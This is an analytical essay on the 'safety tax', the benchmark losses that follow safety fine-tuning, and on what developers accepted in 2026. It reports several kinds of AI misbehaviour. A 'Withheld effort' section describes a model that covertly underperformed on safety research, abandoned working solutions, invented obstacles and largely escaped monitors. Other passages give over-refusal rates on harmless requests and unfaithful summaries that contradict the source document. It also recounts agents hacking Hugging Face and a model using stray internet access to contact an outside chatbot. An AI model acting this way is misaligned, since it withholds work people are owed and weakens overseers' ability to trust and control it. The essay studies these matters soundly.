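|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B, before safety training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

SafeChain lowered average accuracy by 7.09 points. DirectRefusal lowered it by 30.91, leaving the model worse at these problems than before it had learned to reason. The SafeChain paper had reported that its data improved some benchmark scores. Chance may explain part of this disagreement, since SafeChain's ten-point fall on AIME24 amounts to three questions, but it can't explain the 31-point loss from DirectRefusal.

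The researchers also tested two other reasoning models built on the same Qwen model, measuring accuracy only on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered the accuracy of a DeepSeek model from 55.6% to 40.4% and its rate of harmful answers from 50.7% to 6.3%. For LIMO-32B, accuracy fell from 49.5% to 34.9% and harmful answers from 29.5% to 1.2%. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy by only one point, but the model still gave harmful answers to 42.1% of the questions. LIMO-32B lost eight points with SafeChain while its harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%, so greater safety doesn't explain the loss.

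### What could have caused the loss

Garrod's argument is about the biases that shape an ability while a model acquires it. These models had finished learning to reason before their safety training began, so safety training must have damaged or suppressed an ability they already had, rather than made them learn it badly.

Inductive bias still matters. Many settings of the weights would make a model refuse harmful requests, and some of them would preserve its mathematical ability. Which setting fine-tuning finds depends on its ordinary biases. A developer who wanted to avoid the loss might therefore have to change those biases, whereas Garrod worries that changing them makes models generalise worse.

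Forgetting is more plausible here than a direct conflict between the two goals, which seems unlikely because hardly any mathematics problem is a harmful request. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model also loses less ability when the safety data resemble its own writing. That would explain why the DeepSeek model lost so little, since a larger DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain examples. This idea is compatible with forgetting, because text to which a model assigns low probability has a high training loss. Training on such text therefore tends to change the weights more, and larger changes are more likely to overwrite something useful.

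### Rewriting the safety data

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested the suggestion on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B. They had the model rewrite each safety example in its own words, then trained it on the result. They kept the original example if the rewrite was longer than 5,000 tokens or if the model commented on the task instead of doing it.

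Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning benchmarks and responded safely to 38.3% of harmful prompts. The table shows both measures after training on each of three datasets.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original examples | Reasoning, rewritten examples | Safe responses, original | Safe responses, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
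| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |

Rewriting the training examples recovered about three quarters of the loss from DirectRefusal, more than half from R1-ACT and a fifth from STAR-1. With DirectRefusal on the 32-billion-parameter model, the reasoning score fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original examples but only to 60.1% with the rewritten ones. Both versions taught the same behaviour, so teaching a model to refuse can't by itself explain the part of the loss that rewriting recovered.

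It is less clear that the writing style made the difference. Rewriting also breaks up fixed templates, and it helped least with STAR-1, whose examples already contain reasoning about a safety policy. DirectRefusal may have done damage mainly because it repeats one short thought a thousand times. Before training on it, the model answered all of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, but afterwards it answered only about half. Xie and colleagues suggest that the model also repeated its safety phrases in answers to mathematics problems. Some of the answers marked wrong may therefore have been refusals.

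The researchers also report that models lost more reasoning ability when their answers to mathematics problems differed more from their original answers. That is weak evidence about the cause, since a model that used to get most of these problems right has to change its answers to get them wrong. Their experiment with mixed data is more informative. They kept the number of safety examples at 600 and increased the rewritten share from none to all, which raised accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%.

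Two further results suggest that ordinary safety training changes these models far more than it needs to. Ten examples from DirectRefusal were enough to raise safe responses from 38.3% to 89.3%. When Xie and colleagues trained a low-rank adapter on the rewritten examples instead of changing all the weights, the model responded safely to 98.7% of harmful prompts and averaged 59.2% on reasoning, slightly above its original score. The adapter run also used a lower learning rate, so the adapter may not be the only cause of these results. But the model did well on both safety and reasoning, so the two don't conflict on these tests.

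### Protecting existing abilities during training

Sun and colleagues test forgetting more directly, using a projection method that keeps safety updates from interfering with a sample of general tasks. Their results on individual benchmarks are more informative than their headline average, which combines gains in safety with changes in ability.

On Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary safety fine-tuning lowered the score on a test of following precise instructions from 64.3% to 57.3%, and projection brought it back to 63.0%. Ordinary training raised the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely on one benchmark from 44.8% to 90.5%, compared with 87.4% with projection. On a test of understanding deliberately altered sentences, ordinary training lowered the score from 77.6% to 69.5%, but projection recovered almost none of the loss. Forgetting of the abilities in the sample explains the loss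 in instruction following much better than the loss in understanding altered sentences.

The protection was also fairly specific. In a run that used preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers, accuracy on short factual questions fell from 3.3% to 1.6%. Protecting directions from a truthfulness dataset restored it to 3.2%, but using a helpfulness dataset restored it only to 1.9%. This is consistent with particular updates interfering with particular abilities. The scores are so low, though, that the drop could also mean the model became less willing to guess.

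Mixing general examples into the training data is an older remedy for forgetting than projection. Sun and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama-3.1-8B, where two stages of safety training had lowered instruction-following from 67.3% to 43.3%. Adding 10,000 general examples brought it back to 59.2%, and projection to 57.7%. But the model with extra data handled only 75.7% of harmful requests safely, compared with 94.5% for projection and 99.9% for ordinary training. In a separate timing comparison, projection took about 60% longer than ordinary fine-tuning, and mixing in data took more than twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

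On-policy distillation avoids unfamiliar text altogether. The model writes its own answers, and a teacher model supplies a target for each token. Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, made the teacher from a copy of the model by adding a refusal direction to its activations, which caused it to refuse everything. They then found the 50 tokens whose probability this raised most consistently, such as "illegal" and "unethical". The original model answered 100 harmful requests, and training adjusted its probabilities for those 50 tokens only, by minimising

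Σ p(v) ln [p(v)/q(v)], summed over the 50 tokens v

where p is the model's probability for a token and q the teacher's. Taken alone, each term is smallest when p is q/e, or about 37% of q. The training therefore pulls the model towards refusal but stops short of copying a teacher that refuses everything. When the researchers rescaled the 50 probabilities to add up to 1, which removes this brake, Qwen2.5-7B became safer but lost three points of general ability.

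With the brake in place, the share of harmful requests that got past Qwen2.5-7B's refusals fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, and average general ability rose from 68.9% to 69.2%. On three other models, ability fell by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points. Ability suffered more when the loss was applied to every token in the vocabulary. On Llama-3.2-3B, the average score for mathematics and coding was 41.1% that way and 44.9% with the 50 tokens. These models were already fairly safe, so the experiment is a much easier test than making s1.1-32B safe.

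Li and colleagues' comparison with earlier methods shows that similar safety gains can come with very different losses of general ability. On Llama-3.2-3B, a method called W-DOOR reduced the attack success rate from 5.3% to 3.5%, and SafeSteer reduced it to 4.1%. General ability fell from 63.6% to 34.0% with W-DOOR, but only to 62.9% with SafeSteer. A method that preserves ability may also fail to improve safety. In the same comparison, Niu and colleagues' projection method barely affected ability, but on three of the four models it didn't make attacks any less successful.

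### Reinforcement learning on safety and reasoning together

*SAVeR²* trains a model on safety and reasoning problems together, using reinforcement learning. It checks mathematics against known answers and runs code to test it. For safety problems, another language model grades whether the reasoning identifies a harmful request, whether the reasoning or the answer contains anything harmful, whether the two agree, and whether the reply is still useful.

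The method also compares the two kinds of update at each step. If g is the safety update and r the reasoning update, and they point in partly opposite directions, so that g·r is negative, training replaces g with

g − (g·r / ‖r‖²) r

For example, if r is (1, 0) and the safety update g is (−1, 2), the update becomes (0, 2), which no longer works against reasoning. A safety update of (1, 2) stays the same because it already helps reasoning.

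The average safety score of a DeepSeek model with seven billion weights rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while its general ability fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. General ability rose slightly in the models with 1.5 and 14 billion weights. The full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, fell from 86.6% to 85.3% accuracy on MMLU. Removing the projection or the reasoning problems lowered the seven-billion-weight model's mathematics and coding scores by one to four points.

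These numbers don't prove that safety training left general ability intact, because the models also received extra practice at reasoning, which could have made up for any loss. A fair test would compare them with a model that had the same practice but no safety training. The score on one coding benchmark also fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, which the average doesn't show. After training, the model refused 22% of harmless requests, up from 5%, even though its training included harmless examples meant to prevent this. Without those examples, it refused 48%.

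The evidence from these remedies supports forgetting as the main cause of the large losses of general ability, with unfamiliar or repetitive safety data making it worse. Needless refusals probably account for some of the rest. The mechanism in Garrod's argument isn't needed to explain these losses. Projection, low-rank adapters and computing the training loss on 50 tokens all restrict what training can change, so they change the model's inductive bias. In these studies, they were accompanied by better general performance at a similar level of safety, contrary to premise 3.

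### Costs that averages hide

Benchmarks of general ability rarely contain requests that sound sensitive, so they can miss a loss that occurs only on such requests. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, tested for this loss using harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, in English and five other languages. They made a second version of each of four large open models by removing the direction in its weights that produces refusals. A judge model then compared the two versions' answers. They measured the loss in each language as the share of questions on which the judge rated the version without refusals more helpful.

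For most of the models, the loss of helpfulness was greater in most other languages than in English. Protection from harmful answers was also weaker in many of those languages. Even in Chinese, where protection was often about as strong as in English, the loss was usually greater. Outright refusals explained only part of this. On two of the three question sets, both versions refused at similar rates, but the ordinary version gave less complete answers with fewer practical steps.

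Qwen3-32B showed the opposite pattern, with a loss of 57.4% in English and an average of 47.9% in four other languages. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to safety training that often failed to take effect outside English. To check that their method of removing refusals hadn't produced the pattern, they trained two smaller Qwen3 models that differed only in 20,000 examples, which were English safety data for one model and ordinary instructions for the other. The loss was 57.9% in English and 41.6% in other languages.

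The uneven loss matters to users, but it is weak evidence that the model's ability to generalise was damaged. Removing one direction restored the fuller answers, so the model still had the ability.

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, found that safety training can also make a model override its instructions. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim, which in one version agreed with what models believe and in the other contradicted it. They asked 22 models to summarise each document. The gap between the two versions is

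share of faithful summaries when the claim agrees − share when it conflicts

A summary that reported the claim accurately still counted as faithful if it added a separate disclaimer. Every model summarised the agreeable documents faithfully more often than the others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for about 99% of the agreeable documents and 66.7% of the others. The difference was 7.2 percentage points for Llama-3.1 8B and 26.1 for Llama-3.1 70B.

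Some summaries stated the opposite of the document without any warning. The open model Tulu-3 70B did this for 6.2% of conflicting documents on safety topics after supervised fine-tuning and for 46.9% after preference training. A high average summarisation score would hide this failure because most test documents are uncontroversial.

This is a conflict between objectives, at least as developers have written them. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the preference data penalise faithful summaries of false claims. When they rebuilt the data to reward such summaries and repeated the preference training, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. They also deleted part of a single direction from the activations of a Gemma model, which corrected 11 of 12 unfaithful summaries, so the model evidently already had the ability to summarise these documents.

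Their experiment on removing safety data is even more direct evidence against a general safety tax. They trained two versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, with and without the safety examples. Removing the examples made summaries on safety topics more faithful, by 2.2 points after supervised fine-tuning and 7.5 after preference training. But it lowered the average score for general ability from 67.4% to 59.5% after supervised fine-tuning, and from 64.3% to 59.1% after preference training. The safety examples may also teach some general skills, or the models without them may have done worse because they had less training data.

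### Withheld effort

A model may also score badly because it doesn't use an ability it has, without refusing or saying so. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports this behaviour in the company's GPT-6 Astra model. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research, and about 16% on matched tasks presented as capabilities research. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

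The matched tasks show that Astra's shortfall on the safety tasks did not come from damaged coding ability, which would have lowered its scores on both sets. The safety tasks alone could have suggested that it had lost more than a third of its ability. The shortfall was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. It grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

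Studies of the safety tax can make the same mistake. If safety training makes a model object to some kinds of work, its scores on that work may fall even though its knowledge and skills are intact. Researchers can easily check for this by changing the stated purpose of a task while keeping the task itself the same. The loss still matters to anyone who needs the work done, but a better inductive bias for coding wouldn't fix it.

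### Safety data in pretraining

Garrod's argument applies more naturally to pretraining, because pretraining data shape the biases that a model carries into all its later training. *Alignment Pretraining* tested how text about AI affects a model's behaviour by pretraining language models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on another 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data. One model learned from ordinary text, and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as stories and news articles, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

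The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. Some scenarios came from articles and had matching synthetic documents. Others came from textbooks and had none, so they tested whether the effect carried over to new situations. The last column gives average accuracy on seven ability benchmarks after later training.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, articles | Misaligned choices, textbooks | General ability |
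|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 49% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 48% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% | – |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 45% |

All the models then went through identical fine-tuning and preference training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the article scenarios, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. The same later examples led to different behaviour because training started from different weights, so the synthetic documents had changed an inductive bias. Unexpectedly, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one after the later training.

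The loss of ability was modest on average but uneven. The model trained with documents about well-behaved AI fell from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on a test of physical common sense, where guessing gives 50%. Its instruction-following did not change. The synthetic documents were added to the ordinary text without replacing any of it, so a shortage of ordinary text can't explain the drop.

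The researchers' explanation resembles premise 3. Other researchers had selected the web text partly for its effect on several of these benchmarks, so adding anything else was likely to lower the scores. This result is probably the best candidate in the safety-data literature for the effect Garrod predicted, but the evidence is thin. The researchers trained one model per condition, and adding documents throughout pretraining also changed the order of the other documents, so part of the difference may be chance.

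The loss of ability also depended on when the documents were added. When the researchers added them only in a final stage, equal to about 1% of training, the model scored 83% on the science questions and 63% on common sense, though its MMLU score fell from 53% to 47%. Its average ability score was 47%. After later training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen such documents throughout. Most of the improvement in alignment therefore didn't depend on the larger drops in science and common sense scores.

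Removing data seems to do less harm. The filter for discussion of AI flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. The researchers replaced this with repeats of other text, and average ability fell by only about one point. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered out text that could help someone create biological weapons and found no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training on the missing material.

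By design, filtering of this kind raises a model's loss on the removed topic, but it need not change how the model learns everything else. The protection is limited because the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in a prompt. A filter that also removed ordinary biology would make the model worse at that subject, but because it lacked examples rather than because its inductive biases were worse.

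### How widely alignment training changes a model

Safety training would have to change a model broadly to disrupt the biases behind its general performance, and much of it apparently doesn't. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

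Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that training older Claude models on cases resembling a particular test of misbehaviour improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. *Alignment Pretraining* similarly reports that training on documents about well-behaved AI did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

This is limited evidence against the idea that aligning a model usually disturbs everything it has learned. Training with a narrow intended effect can still have wide side effects. For example, training s1.1-32B on a thousand refusals nearly halved its accuracy on mathematics problems. Some alignment training also carries over to very different situations. Kutasov and colleagues trained models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which reduced the models' own misbehaviour on a very different test to about zero. Training on documents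 about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well. Developers want alignment training to generalise this widely, but the more it does, the less they can rely on the narrow effects of earlier methods as evidence that it will leave general ability intact.

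## What lost performance costs a developer

Premise 4 is that leading developers will not accept the drop in performance. Researchers usually report that drop in points of accuracy or as a higher test loss, but a developer can't judge from either whether an intervention is acceptable. Compute and time are more useful units. A scaling law can convert a higher test loss into compute, and an estimate of how fast training methods are improving can convert compute into months.

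### Training competitiveness and performance competitiveness

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, divides competitiveness into two parts. A method has training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead. It has performance competitiveness if the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do.

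A method that produces a capable system isn't necessarily affordable to train, and the reverse is also true. Reinforcement learning in a complicated simulated world might produce an excellent system but take too much compute, especially if the features that make the world safe to learn in also make it hard to simulate. Another of Hubinger's proposals trains a model to imitate a person who answers questions with the model's help. This might be affordable, but the system would perform poorly if hard problems require insights that people can't reproduce by dividing the work into parts.

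If a safety intervention raises a model's loss, the developer can release the weaker model and be less competitive on performance, or spend more on training until the model is as good as it would have been and be less competitive on cost. Either way, the developer also pays the running cost of tools.

### Converting loss into compute

Suppose that an ordinary model's loss falls with training compute C as

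L = a · C^(−α)

and that an intervention raises the loss by a fraction δ at every budget. To get back to the original loss, the developer needs a larger budget C′ for which

(1 + δ) · a · C′^(−α) = a · C^(−α)

Cancelling a and rearranging gives

C′/C = (1 + δ)^(1/α)

For their ordinary autoregressive models, Madsen and colleagues estimated α at 0.06, so 1/α is about 16.7. Any proportional rise in loss is therefore compounded almost 17 times:

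| Rise in loss | Compute needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.02 times |
| 1% | 1.18 times |
| 2% | 1.39 times |
| 5% | 2.25 times |
| 10% | 4.9 times |

Because loss falls so slowly with compute, undoing even a small rise in loss takes a lot of compute. By the same formula, the hundredfold increase in compute that weight-sparse models need, at the low end of Gao and colleagues' range, is equivalent to a loss about 32% higher. These results depend heavily on α. If α were 0.05, undoing a 5% rise in loss would take 2.65 times the compute instead of 2.25, so a developer would have to use a scaling law fitted to its own models.

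Using more training compute usually means training a larger model, which also takes more compute to run. In Madsen and colleagues' fits, the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.528, so a developer who trains with 2.25 times the compute should make the model about 1.5 times as large. It will then need roughly 1.5 times as much compute for every token it produces. For a company with many users, that could matter more than the training run. The developer could keep the original size and train on more text, but would then need more than 2.25 times the training compute.

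### When the loss has a floor

Because text is partly unpredictable, a more realistic formula includes a floor:

L = E + b · C^(−γ)

where E is the irreducible loss. More compute reduces only the part above E.

Madsen and colleagues estimate E at 1.86 for ordinary autoregressive models. If such a model has a loss of 2.5, a 1% rise adds 0.025, which is 3.9% of the reducible part. If γ is 0.234, which makes the two formulas agree at this point, undoing the rise takes 1.18 times the compute under either formula. With a thousand times as much compute, the model's loss falls to about 1.99, only 0.13 above the floor. A 1% rise is then almost 16% of the reducible part, and undoing it takes 1.86 times the compute.

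The same percentage increase in total loss therefore becomes harder to undo as models approach the loss floor. If the intervention instead raises the reducible part by a constant 3.9%, the multiplier stays at 1.18 at every scale. A "1% higher loss" reported at one model size is consistent with either case.

### A fixed multiplier or a growing penalty

If the performance penalty is a fixed multiplier at every scale, a developer can plan for it. A penalty that grows with scale is more serious, and could be almost undetectable in small experiments.

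The intervention might make loss fall slightly more slowly as compute increases, with an exponent of 0.058 instead of 0.060. If the constrained and ordinary models have the same loss at some compute budget, then at a thousand times that budget the constrained model needs 1.27 times as much compute to match the ordinary one, and at a million times it needs 1.61 times as much. Madsen and colleagues' 90% interval for the ordinary exponent is plus or minus 0.002, so an experiment of that size could easily miss this difference.

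Alternatively, a hard constraint might raise the floor. If the floor in the example rises by 0.025, matching an ordinary model with a loss of 2.5 takes 1.19 times the compute, and matching one with a loss of 1.99 takes about 2.5 times. The constrained model can't reach a loss of 1.88 with any amount of compute. The forum page *Alignment Tax* calls the extreme cases "No Tax", where making a model safe loses no performance, and "Max Tax", where it loses all of it. A raised floor could be close to "No Tax" for today's models but close to "Max Tax" for any purpose that requires a loss below the new floor.

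### Why equal loss can hide unequal usefulness

These conversions assume that two models with the same loss are equally useful, but Steerling-8B's MMLU score fell during pretraining while its loss on held-out text stayed about the same.

One reason this can happen is that loss is averaged over tokens. Suppose a model's average loss is 2.0 and an intervention raises it by 1%, or 0.02. If the whole increase falls on 2% of tokens, perhaps the decisive steps in calculations, the loss on those tokens rises by 1, and the model gives the correct token only about 37% of its former probability. Training with 1.18 times the compute would restore the average, but mostly by improving predictions that were already fine. If the increase instead falls on tokens that hardly matter, such as those that decide between two synonyms, converting the increase to compute would exaggerate the harm.

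Developers can avoid part of this problem by plotting scores on the abilities their customers pay for against compute and measuring how much more compute the constrained model needs to reach the same score. They can't do this for every ability, and damage can be concentrated in a single one, as when models lost reasoning ability in refusal training.

### Converting compute into months

Better training methods and data reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability every year. If they reduce it by a factor of g each year, an intervention that multiplies compute by M sets a developer back by

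12 · ln M / ln g months

Estimates of g vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates around 3, using the prices of open models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates only 1.6, but that figure covers only better algorithms, with the data and model size held fixed. Epoch AI's post attributes much of the total gain to better data, which may explain part of the difference.

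The table gives the delay in months for four values of g.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Loss 1% higher | Loss 5% higher | A hundredfold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 4.2 | 21 | 118 |
| 3 times | 1.8 | 8.9 | 50 |
| 10 times | 0.9 | 4.2 | 24 |
| 50 times | 0.5 | 2.5 | 14 |

These delays assume that a developer has a fixed amount of compute, but rivals buy more each year. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. With a tenfold gain in efficiency, the total yearly gain is fiftyfold, so the last row also shows how far a developer would fall behind a rival that matched its spending but didn't use the intervention. A 1% higher loss would put the developer about two weeks behind, and a 5% higher loss would put it about two and a half months behind.

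Whether that is too much depends on the developer's lead, as Hubinger's definition implies. A company three months ahead could accept the 5% loss and stay in front, but a company one month ahead would lose its lead. If the multiplier is fixed and progress is steady, the delay stays constant. If the penalty grows with scale, the delay lengthens with each new generation of models. Faster progress shortens the delay in months, but the rival also gains more ability in each of those months.

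### The price of comparing many runs

Garrod's remedy for ignorance about inductive biases was to train many models with different biases and inspect them throughout training. If a run takes compute T and an audit takes compute A, then k runs with m audits each take

k(T + mA)

Guide Labs pretrained Steerling-8B on 320 GPUs for about 21 days, or roughly 161,000 GPU-hours, and evaluated the model every 50 billion tokens, 24 times in all. Twenty such runs would take 3.2 million GPU-hours, or 14 months on the same machines. If each evaluation included an audit that used 0.1% of a run's compute, the audits would add 2.4% to the total compute. If each audit used 10%, the total would more than triple, to the equivalent of 68 runs.

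Garrod was therefore right that the tools must use little compute. But even if they used none, the developer would still need 20 full training runs. For a single model, that is as much of a burden as a 20% higher loss.

Small-scale trials make it much cheaper to compare many training runs. If each exploratory run uses a thousandth of the final run's compute, and audits shrink in proportion, 20 of them add 2% to the cost of the final run. The developer can also reuse what it learns in later models, whereas a loss of performance from worse biases recurs in every model. These savings depend on the results of small trials holding at full size.

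Results from small trials sometimes don't hold in the full training run. The masking schedule that damaged Steerling-8B had done slightly better in trials on models with about one billion weights. Late in the full run, the labelled and unlabelled concepts also began to carry overlapping information, which had not happened in the trials.

Forecasts from small runs can also be wrong by more than the effect a developer is looking for. For Steerling-8B, the formula with a floor predicted a loss that was 0.11 too low, and a formula without one predicted a loss that was 0.47 too low. If α is 0.06, those errors correspond to factors of about 2 and 24 in compute, while a 1% difference in loss corresponds to a factor of only 1.18. Training ordinary and constrained models side by side at several sizes would help, because errors that affect both would largely cancel.

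Some advantages grow with scale, which a single small trial can't reveal. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for processing text. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ operations of training compute and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. An intervention that interfered with such an advantage would look much less harmful in a small trial than in a frontier model. But the experiments were small, and the paper extrapolates from them by about five orders of magnitude.

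A developer that discards models that fail a safety audit will find it harder to avoid repeated attempts at full size. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, describes such an audit as giving developers a "mulligan", a golf term for a free second shot, but the second attempt isn't free if it requires another training run. Hubinger warns that a method could lose its training competitiveness if models almost never pass. In the earlier example with an 18% pass rate, audits that caught every failure a tenth of the way through training would cut the average compute needed to produce a passing model from 5.6 full runs to the equivalent of about 1.5. More frequent audits could therefore save compute overall.

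### Paying the tax and reducing it

According to an EA Forum entry, Paul Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with the alignment tax. One is to get developers to accept it, by persuading them individually or helping them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by making existing algorithms easier to align or by advancing algorithms that are already easy to align.

Better research that halved a 5% performance loss would also roughly halve the delay, from 4.2 months to 2.1 by Epoch AI's best guess. If all developers agreed to use the same intervention, each would still be delayed by 4.2 months, but none would fall behind its rivals as a result.

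Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* makes a similar distinction between a larger safety budget and better safety technology, but says developers may not always weigh the two sensibly. The tradeoff model works well for a developer that takes the risks seriously but is in a hurry, or one whose staff can bargain for the changes that add the most safety for a given loss of usefulness. It works badly when the pressure for safety comes from regulators, the public or poorly informed employees. The developer then has reason to choose whatever satisfies them, even if another measure would add more safety with less loss of usefulness.

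A developer may ignore an intervention that barely reduces performance because nobody is asking for it, and may adopt one that greatly reduces performance because a law requires it. Both cases complicate premise 4. Redwood Research also points out that a more capable developer may spend more on safety, because additional capability is worth less to it.

The required spending may change as AI becomes more capable. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) treats the safety tax as the ratio of safety investment to capability investment needed at each level of capability. Some problems have solutions that are inexpensive to apply once found, such as error-correcting codes for noisy signals. Others, such as computer security, need continued work because the technology keeps creating new weaknesses. Cotton-Barratt thinks how high the tax peaks probably matters most to whether developers can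 coordinate, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts and where the tax settles.

Changed inductive biases could produce several of these patterns. Research into which biases are safe is mostly an upfront expense that adds to the peak. A fixed multiplier on training compute remains after that research is complete, and a raised floor makes the tax grow with capability. Cotton-Barratt expects the tax for AI to peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. If so, experience with current models might understate the tax developers will face later.

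### Whether the tax can be negative

Some trade-off between safety and capability is probably unavoidable across a developer's work. Testing helps improve a product up to a point, but further testing takes staff and compute away from building the next model. A system that waits for people to approve its plans is slower than one that doesn't, and a system without internet access can do less. These trade-offs don't involve inductive bias, and they would remain even if safety interventions never reduced test performance. The practical questions are how much capability is lost and whether a safe system would still be capable enough for important work, such as alignment research.

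An individual technique could still improve both safety and capability, which some alignment researchers call a negative alignment tax. Their main example is training on human feedback, which made language models less toxic and much more useful. Leading developers adopted it for commercial reasons. A competitor gains nothing by leaving out a safety technique that is also the best way to build a capable model.

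Critics object that this example should compare the model with one trained for helpfulness alone, not with one fresh from pretraining. A pretrained model is bad at following instructions, so feedback that rewards both helpfulness and harmlessness will make it more useful even if the harmlessness part reduces the gain. They also argue that the same money might have bought more capability elsewhere, in which case the developer still gives up some capability for safety. And a technique that makes today's models more useful doesn't necessarily make it easier to build a safe superhuman system than an unsafe one.

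The objection about the comparison is convincing for human feedback, but two results already described come closer to answering it. Zahraei and colleagues' models did worse without their safety examples, though perhaps only because they had less training data. Preventive steering improved accuracy on Faroese questions. These are gains on particular tasks, and nobody has shown that either method is the best use of a developer's compute.

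### What developers accepted in 2026

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are the clearest recent test of premise 4. In July, its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. Stricter security requirements caused "significant costs and delays" to frontier research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

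OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Classifiers read a model's internal activations at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators. Staff must pause the run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Help Net Security reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute being monitored. OpenAI said it would not pass the expense on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

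These classifiers are inspection tools, so premise 2 is false of them as long as their results don't feed back into training. Their use still shows that a leading developer will accept a sizeable running cost. If the 20% applied to an entire training budget, it would be equivalent to raising the loss by about 1.1%.

In September, a configuration error gave one of OpenAI's research models limited internet access, and the model contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this was the second pause in three months and that training resumed without internet access.

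At Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold yearly gain in training efficiency, the 25 days of the two pauses correspond to a 17% gain. Forgoing that gain is equivalent to a model's loss being just under 1% higher. This estimate is rough. It is too high in one respect, because much of OpenAI's other research continued during the pauses, but it leaves out the longer delay to the largest run and the holding back of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company held back that model to meet its safety standards, and acknowledges that the new requirements slow down releases.

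Other developers didn't necessarily follow OpenAI. Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down, The Next Web reported, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's caution with Meta's acceleration. OpenAI said that pausing training and evaluation put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's proposal for common rules. OpenAI has also said that it will push for international standards on when development should slow or stop, even if capabilities then advance more slowly. This is an attempt to apply the tax to every developer, and it fits Leike's view that competition limits what one company can sacrifice alone.

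OpenAI's choices are better evidence about training competitiveness than about performance competitiveness, because the company accepted delay and extra compute but did not give customers a permanently weaker model. It also acted after serious security failures, when the danger was obvious. A developer might be less willing to accept 1% higher loss in every future model for the sake of interpretability, whose benefits are harder to demonstrate. No leading developer appears to have published a limit on how much performance it would sacrifice for safety, so the point at which premise 4 becomes true is still a matter of judgement. The events of 2026 suggest that this point is above a one-off sacrifice equivalent to about 1% higher loss, at least for a company that has just had a serious accident.
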